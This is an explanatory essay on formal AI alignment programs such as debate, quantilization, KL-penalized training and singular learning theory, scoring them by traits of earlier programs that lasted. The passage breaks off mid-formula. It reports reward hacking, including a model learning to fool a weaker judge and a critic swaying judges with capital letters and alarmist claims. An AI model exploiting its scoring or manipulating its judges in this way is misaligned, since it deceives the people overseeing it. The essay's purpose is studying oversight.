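# Prospects of current formal alignment programs, judged by the traits of earlier ones that lasted

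## Formal alignment programs and the earlier ones that lasted

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people who supervise them. Most alignment research is experimental. Researchers train a model, test it and adjust the training. A smaller group starts from mathematics, defining some part of the problem, such as what it means for one agent to trust another, precisely enough to prove things about it. These definitions and theorems make up a formalism, and a sustained research effort around one formalism is a formal program.

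Five formal programs are prominent in 2026: singular learning theory, natural latents, heuristic arguments, infra-Bayesianism and guaranteed-safe AI. Their results are still coming in. Four older formalisms, from 2013 to 2018, have a longer record, which gives some evidence about which kinds of formal work last. "Survivor" here means an earlier alignment formalism that people outside its founding group still use.

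### Why theorems, and who has to judge them

A test covers only the inputs that the testers try. If a model fails badly on one input in a million, a test of 10,000 random inputs will miss the failure about 99% of the time. More testing helps, but not if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if its answers are too hard for the evaluators to check. A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has tried. But a proof about an agent with unlimited computing time applies to a real system only to the extent that the differences between the two don't affect the result, and somebody has to establish that separately.

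People usually have to judge formal programs before the programs finish. Funders decide whether to start or renew a grant. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, for example, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal thank Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, for supporting experiments on a formalism that was by then eight years old. Researchers decide where to spend several years of work. Companies and governments may have to decide whether a theorem can count as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Critics need to know which failures would count against a program and which are ordinary delays.

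### The mathematics the programs share

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. For a language model the usual loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 costs 0.69, a probability of 1/100 costs 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the loss $L$ by changing the weights $w$ in small steps:

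$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Nobody picks the final weights by hand, so it is hard to say what a trained network computes. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which raises a reward (a score for whole outputs) instead of lowering a prediction loss.

The expectation $E[X]$ of a random quantity $X$ is the average of its possible values, weighted by probability. Its variance $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ is the expected squared distance from that average. If a tester averages $n$ independent samples, the variance of the result is $\mathrm{Var}(X)/n$, so the typical error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Each additional decimal digit of accuracy therefore requires a hundred times as many samples.

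A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing some data, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them: $P(h \mid d) = P(d \mid h)\,P(h)/P(d)$. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with a prior of 1/2 on each. Three heads in a row have probability 1 if the coin is two-headed and 1/8 if it is fair, so the posterior that it is two-headed is 8/9.

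The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $Q$ has moved from another, $P$:

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \log \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are the same. Mutual information is a special case, the divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It therefore measures how much one can learn about one variable from the other. The mutual information between two independent coin tosses is 0, while between a fair coin toss and an exact record of its result it is $\log 2$.

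KL divergence is already used in ordinary practice. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the standard method, which maximizes expected reward while penalizing divergence from the original model. The same paper links smaller penalties to more reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its scoring and neglects the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows how this happens with a small numerical example. A selector draws $n$ outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score on an imperfect measure. The KL divergence between this "best-of-$n$" distribution and the original is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for $n = 16$. As $n$ grows, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the selector increasingly picks a single output that the measure overrates.

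### Four earlier programs

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early mathematical work on alignment. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution, such as those a human might take, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the best. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so no expected harm can rise by more than that factor, even a harm that nobody thought to specify. For the top 10%, the factor is 10, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

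*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposes training models through debate. Two copies of a model argue over a question, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards each debater for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper proves that in an idealized version, with perfect play and a judge limited to quick computations, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. A judge who just checks answers can settle only questions in NP, which is presumably a much smaller class.

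*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) deals with uncertainty about mathematics. It treats a reasoner's probability for an unproved statement as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. It requires that no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits from those prices. The MIRI team found an algorithm that meets this criterion and proved that any reasoner meeting it has many desirable properties, but called the result "ultimately impractical".

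The tiling-agents work began with a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff at MIRI. They asked how an agent that acts only on proofs could approve a successor that reasons the same way. Löb's theorem is the obstacle. It says that if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it already proves P. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, and an agent designed in the obvious way can approve only successors with weaker reasoning than its own.

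### Which of them people still use

Debate has by far the widest use. Irving took the idea to Google DeepMind, where he, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras repaired a weakness in the theory. The honest debater in the original version might need exponentially many steps of computation, but a polynomial number is enough in the version they presented in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). According to Quanta Magazine, the first findings that a debate between two language models helps a judge came in 2024, six years after debate was proposed.

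*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the only source of reward. When the weaker model judged solutions without a critic, the Gemini model soon learned to fool it, and reward kept rising while accuracy fell. When a second copy of the Gemini model criticized each solution first, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability matters more because on tasks without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

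The experiment also took some engineering. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a commentary on the same experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critic used bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws, and that accuracy collapsed in early runs until the team limited the length of the critiques. The theorem didn't predict this problem because it assumes a judge who isn't swayed by such tactics.

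People with no tie to the founders use debate too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three, and in those the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), by a group based largely in Argentina, found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single advocate did not improve it. Results with AI judges were mixed.

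Government researchers use debate for a different purpose. The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute took scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, as its first focus, and the institute devotes a series of articles to debate as a way of doing it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), from the same institute, lays out what a developer would have to show before debate training could support a claim of safety. One requirement is that doing well in the debate game implies being mostly honest, which is close to the founders' original claim and still unproved for real models.

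Quantilization survives mainly among theorists. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapted it to agents whose reward signal is faulty, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gave it a tidier definition for use in theorems about power-seeking. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), on agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum, also cites it. Practitioners are less enthusiastic. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind discusses limited optimization, the family of methods that includes quantilization, and does not expect such conservative methods to be worth the loss in performance.

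The KL penalty in ordinary training resembles quantilization, since both keep a model close to a distribution that people have some reason to trust. Ignoring ties, a quantilizer's KL divergence from its trusted distribution is $\log(1/q)$. But engineers seem to have adopted the penalty because generated text degenerated without it, and Taylor's guarantee doesn't carry over, because a limit on KL divergence restrains only the average change in log-probability. A rare and harmful output can still become far more than $1/q$ times as likely.

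Logical induction has a smaller following. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, recommends it for programs that decide whether to cooperate by trying to prove what the other program will do. Such a program either finds a proof in the time allowed or doesn't, and a logical inductor would supply a degree of confidence in between. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026), a November paper on idealized prediction, also cites it. Both papers use logical induction as a definition, and nobody runs the algorithm on anything of practical size.

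Tiling barely counts as having lasted. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the same question using agents that weigh probabilities instead of searching for proofs, which avoids the Löbian obstacle. But Abram Demski spent years at MIRI, so the paper is weak evidence of interest from outside. Elsewhere, the 2013 draft is mostly cited rather than used. Two October 2026 papers on self-improving AI, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* and *The Self-Improvement Problem*, list it in their references. The question has become more pressing, but that has brought the formalism few users.

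### Three traits of the survivors

One explanation for these different outcomes is that the formal work that lasted shares three traits: contact with empirical evidence, modest scope, and closeness to how models are actually trained. Each trait is a matter of degree and can be scored from 0 to 3.

Empirical contact means testing a program's claims with experiments that could go against them. Debate was tested this way from the beginning, while tiling offered nothing comparable to test. In the founding debate paper's toy experiment, debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, whose accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later experiments went against debate. Carro and colleagues recount that short debates about reading passages failed to help judges in 2022, and that a 2024 study found no consistent gain from debate over judges' direct answers when the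 debaters had no private information. Researchers responded by looking for the conditions under which debate works.

Quantilization is the clearest case of modest scope, meaning that the central claim is bounded and useful even if the rest of the program fails. Taylor's inequality is a single line of algebra, and it would hold even if safe agents could not be built this way. MIRI concedes in its announcement that quantilizers do badly in repeated games (the factor of 10 can multiply with every decision, so ten decisions allow a factor of ten billion) and that much depends on the choice of trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of MIRI's research problems, compares the method to drawing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, then raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from.

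Closeness to real training is how closely the mathematics describes the weights, data and optimizer of actual networks. Debate is a training procedure, and Irving and colleagues stressed that it does not restrict the debaters' structure, so Google DeepMind could apply it to a Gemini model eight years later. The tiling work describes an agent that proves theorems about its successors before it acts, and no widely used AI system works like that.

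These traits only loosely fit the programs that lasted. "AI Safety via Debate" was ambitious, aiming for honest answers to questions far beyond the judge's own abilities. "Logical Induction" had no experiments and little to do with neural networks, yet theorists still use it. There are also few cases, and whoever chooses them already knows which ones lasted.

### The five current programs

- Singular learning theory: the research group Timaeus and the mathematician Daniel Murfet build on Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory to measure how complex a trained network effectively is and how its internal structure develops during training.
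- Natural latents: John Wentworth and David Lorell want to prove when two different minds that model the same world must arrive at concepts that translate into each other.
- Heuristic arguments: the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, wants to estimate what a network will do, rare failures included, by deduction from its weights instead of by sampling its behaviour.
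- Infra-Bayesianism: Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators want to prove performance guarantees for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe in full.
- Guaranteed-safe AI: David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, with backing from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency for a related programme, want proofs that an AI system meets a stated safety requirement, relative to an explicit mathematical model of the world.

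## How to test a program for the survival traits

Two people can agree that modest scope matters and still disagree about whether infra-Bayesianism has it, because one has a particular theorem in mind and the other is thinking of the program's ambitions. Before they can score anything consistently, they have to agree on what they are scoring and as of when. Five steps take care of most of this:

1. Name the central claim, meaning the theorem or conjecture on which the case for funding or joining the program rests, together with its assumptions.
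2. Write down the hoped-for safety payoff separately. A safety payoff is a change in how developers train, test or release a real AI system that they owe to the program.
3. Fix a date, and ignore everything that came out after it.
4. Score each trait from 0 to 3 on the evidence available at that date.
5. For each score above 0, write down a finding that would lower it.

The last step is easy to skip. But a scorer who can't think of any such finding is probably scoring the founders' reputation.

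### The three scales

| Score | Empirical contact | Modest scope | Closeness to real training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No experiment that could have gone against the claim | A claim to settle alignment as a whole | An idealized agent |
| 1 | Toy problems, or networks with random weights | A claim to settle one large part of alignment, of little use if the rest of the program fails | A learner in the abstract, or the outputs of any model |
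| 2 | Trained networks in the laboratory | A bounded claim that is useful alone, but with assumptions that are unstated or that nobody can check | Neural networks or their training, with the weights, data or optimizer simplified |
| 3 | Models in public use | One bounded quantity with stated assumptions | The actual weights, data and optimizer |

When the evidence falls between two levels, it is safer to take the lower one and note why. The three numbers should stay separate because they are ranks, not amounts, and nobody knows how much experiment makes up for a given level of ambition.

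The case for empirical contact comes mostly from the history of science. Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of what limits such engines in 1824. Theory without observation has a worse record. Farmers and breeders knew for thousands of years that offspring resemble their parents and that some animals leave more offspring than others, yet hardly anyone deduced natural selection before Darwin and Wallace. Long arguments also accumulate mistakes. If each of ten steps has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole argument has only a 35% chance, and it is hard to find the faulty step without observations. Einstein's general relativity is the standard counterexample, but there are few others.

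An experiment can't refute a correct theorem. It can show that the assumptions fail in real systems, or that the theorem is no help in the cases people care about. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a good example of a test that could have gone wrong. Working at OpenAI, they measured how a language model's true reward changes under best-of-$n$ selection on an imperfect measure. They proposed the formula

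$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $R$ is the true reward, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. They chose this formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$. Then they ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the formula predicted the results well.

Gao and colleagues warn in the same paper that their curves may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the measure on purpose, which theirs were not. A score of 3 for empirical contact therefore means only that a claim has undergone the best tests available, and future systems may still behave differently.

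The argument for modest scope is that it helps researchers avoid the "elegance traps" described in *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, an essay from 2025. In such a trap, researchers get a promising result, then keep extending their one big program to more depth and generality long after it has stopped producing new ideas or uses. They may also add applications that don't really depend on the theory. The essay concedes that Georg Cantor, Paul Dirac and Andrew Wiles also followed their sense of elegance while others were slow to understand or apply their ideas. It argues that more testing and explaining could have brought such breakthroughs sooner, which is plausible but hard to check.

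If the essay is right, a program's scope score can fall without anyone finding an error. For example, if the founders proved a bounded theorem five years ago and now seek funding to build a general theory of agency on it, the general theory is the claim to score.

*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay on an online forum, makes the argument for closeness to real training. The "sharp left turn" is a scenario from Nate Soares of MIRI, in which AI capabilities jump and the alignment methods that worked on weaker systems stop working. Researchers preparing for this have to make assumptions about systems that don't exist yet. More assumptions let them prove more, but each one may turn out to be false. The essay considers it too strong to assume that future systems will resemble the language models of 2023. Assuming only that they will be agents of some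 kind, as much of MIRI's work did, is in its view too weak to make progress. As a compromise, it assumes that they will be neural networks.

This assumption also brings in problems that a theory of ideal agents leaves out. For example, gradient descent might produce a model that pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded, a problem that exists only because people build AI by training it. A commenter on the essay objects that alignment also has to survive when trained networks design successors that may not be neural networks. A similar question motivated the tiling work, so a program that scores low for closeness could in principle be early rather than irrelevant.

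### The outcome to forecast

The scores should help predict an outcome that people can check later. A suitable outcome is that people outside the founding group rely on the program's quantity or guarantee in a safety decision about a real system within a stated number of years.

The founding group includes the founders' employees, students and regular co-authors. A safety decision is a choice about whether or how to train, test or release a model. A real system is one that people use or that a developer intends to release. A decision relies on a guarantee only if the document justifying the decision names the guarantee and the decision would have been different, or harder to defend, without it.

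The test requires a document because credit is hard to assign in science. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* asks which parts of a cellphone would not exist without the theory of relativity, a question with no clean answer. It would count if a developer delayed a release because a formal estimate of the model's rare failures came out too high, and said so in its safety report. The UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketch for debate doesn't count, since it concerns no particular system.

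This is a stricter test than survival, because theorists can keep a formalism alive for decades just by proving things with it. The length of the forecast also matters. Debate took six years to get its first good results with language models, so a forecast over two or three years would mostly measure how slow theory is.

It is tempting to add outside use as a fourth trait, since a program that strangers have already adopted looks like a better bet. But the survivors are by definition the formalisms that outsiders use, and outside use is also most of the outcome. A test that included it would find that people use the programs that people use. Debate would score high and tiling low on that basis alone, and the apparent success of the test would say nothing about experiments, scope or closeness to training. (Whether the three traits predict anything even without this flaw is a separate question.)

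The top level of empirical contact comes close to the same mistake, because outsiders often run the experiments on public models. But a program reaches that level by being tested, no matter who runs the test, and its founders can run one themselves without waiting for others to adopt their work. For example, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) checked whether publicly available reward models had the kind of extreme scores that its theorems warned about. The computing took about 13 hours on a single Nvidia chip.

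### Quantilization, scored twice

Taylor's quantilizer makes a good worked example because the theorem has stayed the same while AI changed around it. Write $\gamma$ for the trusted distribution, $Q$ for the quantilizer's distribution and $c$ for any cost that is never negative. The central claim has two parts. One is the $1/q$ bound on expected cost, which in symbols is:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

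The other is that no policy with this guarantee achieves more expected utility than the quantilizer. If a policy gave an action $a$ a probability above $\gamma(a)/q$, a cost that falls on that action alone would break the bound. So any policy with the guarantee has to keep the probability of every action $a$ at or below $\gamma(a)/q$. Within those limits, a policy maximizes expected utility by giving the most useful action as much probability as its limit allows and continuing down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

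The hoped-for benefit was much larger. Powerful AI systems would be able to pursue a badly specified goal without taking bizarre shortcuts. MIRI's example of such a shortcut was a system that sets out to cure cancer and reduces cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common.

The first scoring date is 29 November 2015, when MIRI announced the paper. The paper scores 0 for empirical contact, since the announcement describes theorems and no experiments. It scores 3 for modest scope, because its claim is about one bounded quantity and its assumptions are explicit. This score would fall to 2 if it turned out that nobody could check the trusted distribution in practice. The paper scores 0 for closeness to real training, because the theorem describes an agent with a utility function and a list of possible actions, and doesn't involve training.

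The second date is December 2024, by which time quantilizers had been tested directly. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained them on three small tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Each task had a flawed reward. The hopping robot, for example, earned reward for leaning forward, when the real aim was to keep moving without falling over. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the human demonstrations that scored highest on the flawed reward. They beat systems that simply maximized it, because those systems leaned forward and fell over or found similar tricks. But in driving and pinball they did somewhat worse than a system that imitated all the demonstrations. Their best result came in hopping, where Taylor's guarantee didn't apply. The guarantee did apply in pinball,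 but the results there were only fair.

That earns a 1 for empirical contact. A generous scorer might give it a 2 because the pinball player was a deep neural network, but these were toy tasks. The scope score stays at 3. Carey made the assumptions more precise by proving that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the flawed reward can overstate true performance but can understate it by at most a fixed amount. If it can understate it without limit, plain imitation has the better guarantee.

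Closeness rises to 1 because developers, independently of Taylor's work, had started building AI systems from language models, which learn to imitate text that people wrote. The outputs of such a model are roughly the kind of distribution that a quantilizer needs. Commenters on the introductory post *explained simply quantilizers* describe building one by sampling many outputs, using a reward model to estimate where the top fraction begins, and keeping an output from above that line. They add that best-of-$n$ selection is almost as good. It obeys Taylor's cost bound with $q = 1/n$, because an output can be selected only if it appears among the $n$ samples, which has probability at most $n\,\gamma(a)$. The score goes no higher because the theorem still describes only outputs, not weights or optimizers.

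The harder question is whether to credit quantilization with the KL penalty. By 2024 the penalty was everywhere. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, wrote that developers had trained all the leading language models with it, and called quantilization "closely related". The resemblance is real, but the history points elsewhere. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty at OpenAI to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\rho$ the original one, they replaced the reward $r$ for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ with

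$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

They used the method partly to keep the model in the range where the reward was still valid, which is close to Taylor's motive. But they credit it to earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others and don't cite Taylor. Jaques's *Sequence Tutor* (2016) took the idea from control theory, where it goes back to at least 2007.

The KL penalty is better scored as a separate formalism. Its central claim is that a small divergence keeps a model where its reward is accurate. It scores 3 for empirical contact, although the experiments partly went against it. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like stopping training early, with no measurable gain in true reward at a given divergence. Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral, a publicly released model, and found that the fine-tuned model could exploit behavior the original had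 not ruled out.

The penalty scores 2 for scope because the claim depends on how large the errors in the reward can be. Kwa and colleagues proved that if extreme errors are common enough, a model can earn unlimited measured reward with almost no divergence and no real improvement. The reward models they examined seemed free of this problem, but nobody can check future ones. The penalty also scores 2 for closeness because the theory describes the best possible model under the penalty, and Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between that model and what their optimizer reached after two million samples.

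| Formalism | Date | Empirical contact | Modest scope | Closeness to real training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilization | November 2015 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Quantilization | December 2024 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| KL-penalized training | December 2024 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Quantilization had not reached the outcome by the second date. No developer is known to have used the $1/q$ bound in deciding how to train or release a model. *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, last edited that month, calls it more a theoretical tool than "a practical buildable design". A scorer who treated the KL penalty as quantilization's descendant would have recorded a great success instead, so this judgment about ancestry matters more than any of the scores.

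The example also shows that the traits reveal little about a very young program. Most new theories start with 0 for empirical contact only because nobody has had time to run an experiment. Scoring closeness in 2015 partly meant guessing what AI would look like in 2024, and few people would have guessed systems that imitate human text. Only the score for scope was informative from the start, and it didn't lead to adoption. For a new program, it is probably more useful to ask what experiment could raise the empirical score within two years, and whether anyone plans to run it. It is also fairer to compare programs of similar age.

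### Common mistakes in scoring

The most common mistake is to score a program's mission instead of its claim. Someone who remembers quantilization as a plan for making superintelligent AI safe will give it 0 for scope, although the theorem deserves 3. The opposite mistake is to score a program too high by judging it on a small, tidy lemma. Nearly every ambitious program contains one that would earn a 3, even though the funding proposal depends on something far bigger.

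People also mistake illustrations for tests. Carey chose video pinball because players could already run up the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. A system that maximized the score was likely to find this trick, so the quantilizer's win over it was mostly an illustration. The comparison with plain imitation was a test because nobody could be sure of the result, and the quantilizer lost on two of the three tasks. A useful check on any experiment is to ask what result would have embarrassed the founders and whether they said so beforehand.

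Wide use doesn't show that a program has the survival traits. Developers can use a method for years because it seems to work and everyone else uses it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls KL penalties "ubiquitous" in reinforcement learning for language models, yet finds little research on how the way they are applied affects the results.

Scores need dates because practice changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that its publisher has since updated, reports that most implementations of training on human feedback still used the KL penalty in 2026. But opinion has started to shift in training for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some researchers want to drop the penalty because they consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning, and *SAGE* (2026) lists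 several methods that weaken or remove it. A score from 2024 would not reflect this shift.

Finally, a high score can easily be mistaken for evidence of safety. When Ziegler's team at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote fluent English. It learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked as worst. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The penalty had kept the text natural, as intended, but it did not prevent the explicit content.

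## Singular learning theory: what it measures

Singular learning theory is a theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It measures the complexity of models whose weights are partly redundant, such as neural networks. Murfet, Timaeus and their collaborators hope to use this measure to find out what a network learns and when.

### Why counting weights goes wrong

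Many neural networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Doubling every weight leading into such a neuron and halving every weight leading out leaves the network's function unchanged. So does swapping two neurons along with their connections. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the function.

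In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet told Filan that redundancies that exist at every weight setting, like the doubling and halving, are fairly boring. The interesting ones, like the neuron with no output, exist only at certain settings. They can make one solution simpler than another even though both use the same network.

Classical statistics assumes that different weights give different predictions, and that any tiny change in the weights has a measurable effect. Models that meet both conditions are regular, and all others are singular. In a regular model, the loss is bowl-shaped near its minimum, and the posterior narrows to a bell curve around the best weights as data accumulate. But in a trained deep network, the loss bends upwards in far fewer directions than there are weights, as Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent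 Framework*. The classical approximation contains the logarithm of the product of the curvatures, so a single direction with zero curvature makes it infinite.

### The free energy formula

Let $L_n(w)$ be the average loss of weights $w$ on $n$ samples, and $\varphi(w)$ the prior over weights. Since the loss is an average of $-\log p$, the probability that the model gives to all the data is $e^{-nL_n(w)}$. Averaging this over the prior and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

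$$F_n = -\log \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

A model has low free energy if it fits the data well over a large share of its possible weights. If two models have equal prior probability, the difference between their free energies is the logarithm of the posterior odds between them. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the proof that for large $n$

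$$F_n = n\,L_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

Here $w_0$ is a setting of the weights with the lowest expected loss, so the first term measures fit. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ is a positive rational number that measures complexity. The multiplicity $m$, a whole number that is at least 1, determines a smaller correction. $O(1)$ is a random remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows.

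In a regular model with $d$ weights, $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$. The formula then reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) explains that $\lambda$ replaces $d/2$ in singular models. It is usually smaller than $d/2$.

The learning coefficient comes from a volume. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weights whose expected loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\epsilon$,

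$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

for some constant $c$. After $n$ samples, weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ have almost no posterior probability. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL_n(w_0)}\,V(1/n)$, and its negative logarithm gives the terms in $\lambda$ and $m$.

To calculate $\lambda$ exactly, mathematicians use a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees coordinates $u$ in which the excess loss is a product of powers $u_j^{2k_j}$, while the volume element gains factors $|u_j|^{h_j}$. The smallest of the ratios $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ is $\lambda$, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that share this minimum at a single point. Mathematicians have completed this calculation for only a few families of models.

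### Two models with two weights each

Suppose the correct output is always zero. A regular model might predict $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which gives an excess loss proportional to $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. A singular model might predict $w_1w_2x$, which gives an excess loss proportional to $w_1^2w_2^2$. The regular model has a single best setting, $w_1 = w_2 = 0$. The singular model fits perfectly whenever either weight is zero, so its best settings form a cross.

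Substituting $w_1 = u_1$ and $w_2 = u_1u_2$ turns the regular model's loss into $u_1^2(1+u_2^2)$ and multiplies the area element by $|u_1|$, so $\lambda = (1+1)/2 = 1$, half the number of weights. The singular model's loss is already a product, and each weight gives a ratio of $1/2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

At $n = 10{,}000$, $\log n$ is 9.21 and $\log\log n$ is 2.22. The complexity terms are:

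- regular model: $1 \times 9.21 = 9.21$
- singular model: $\tfrac12 \times 9.21 - 2.22 = 2.39$

The difference of 6.82 corresponds to odds of about 900 to 1 in favour of the singular model, ignoring the bounded remainder. The singular model also has more volume near the minimum loss. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, about 0.008% of the regular model's settings come within 0.0001 of the minimum, compared with 5.6% of the singular model's.

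### How a simple solution gives way to an accurate one

The same formula applies to separate regions of one network's weight space. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider one region around a simple solution and another around a solution that is more accurate but more complex. If the accurate solution's loss is lower by $\Delta L$ and its learning coefficient is higher by $\Delta\lambda$, the posterior favours the simple solution as long as

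$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}$$

With $\Delta L = 0.001$ and $\Delta\lambda = 5$, the right-hand side is 5,000, and the switch comes near $n = 54{,}500$.

| Samples $n$ | Penalty for the simple solution's worse fit, $n\,\Delta L$ | Penalty for the accurate solution's complexity, $\Delta\lambda \log n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 46.1 |
| 49,000 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
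| 60,000 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 57.6 |

As the number of samples grows from 49,000 to 60,000, the odds go from roughly 150 to 1 in favor of the simple solution to 150 to 1 against it. Researchers call such a rapid shift a phase transition.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see a danger here for alignment. The accurate solution might be the behaviour developers want, with all its exceptions and fine distinctions, while the simple one might be a shortcut that works on most of the training examples. Even if only the intended behaviour achieves the lowest possible loss, a learner with limited data may settle on the shortcut.

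### The local learning coefficient and how to estimate it

Watanabe's $\lambda$ describes a whole model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined a version for a single trained network in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. At a local minimum $w^*$ of the expected loss, the local learning coefficient (LLC) is the exponent $\lambda(w^*)$ in the volume formula, counting only weights in a small ball around $w^*$. If the excess loss near $w^*$ is a sum of eight squares, the LLC is 4, no matter how many other weights the network has. Each halving of the permitted error requires about $\lambda(w^*)$ more bits to specify the weights. Smoothly relabelling the weights doesn't change the LLC, but it can change older curvature-based measures.

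Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises when noise disturbs the weights:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(E[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

The expectation is over weights drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right)$$

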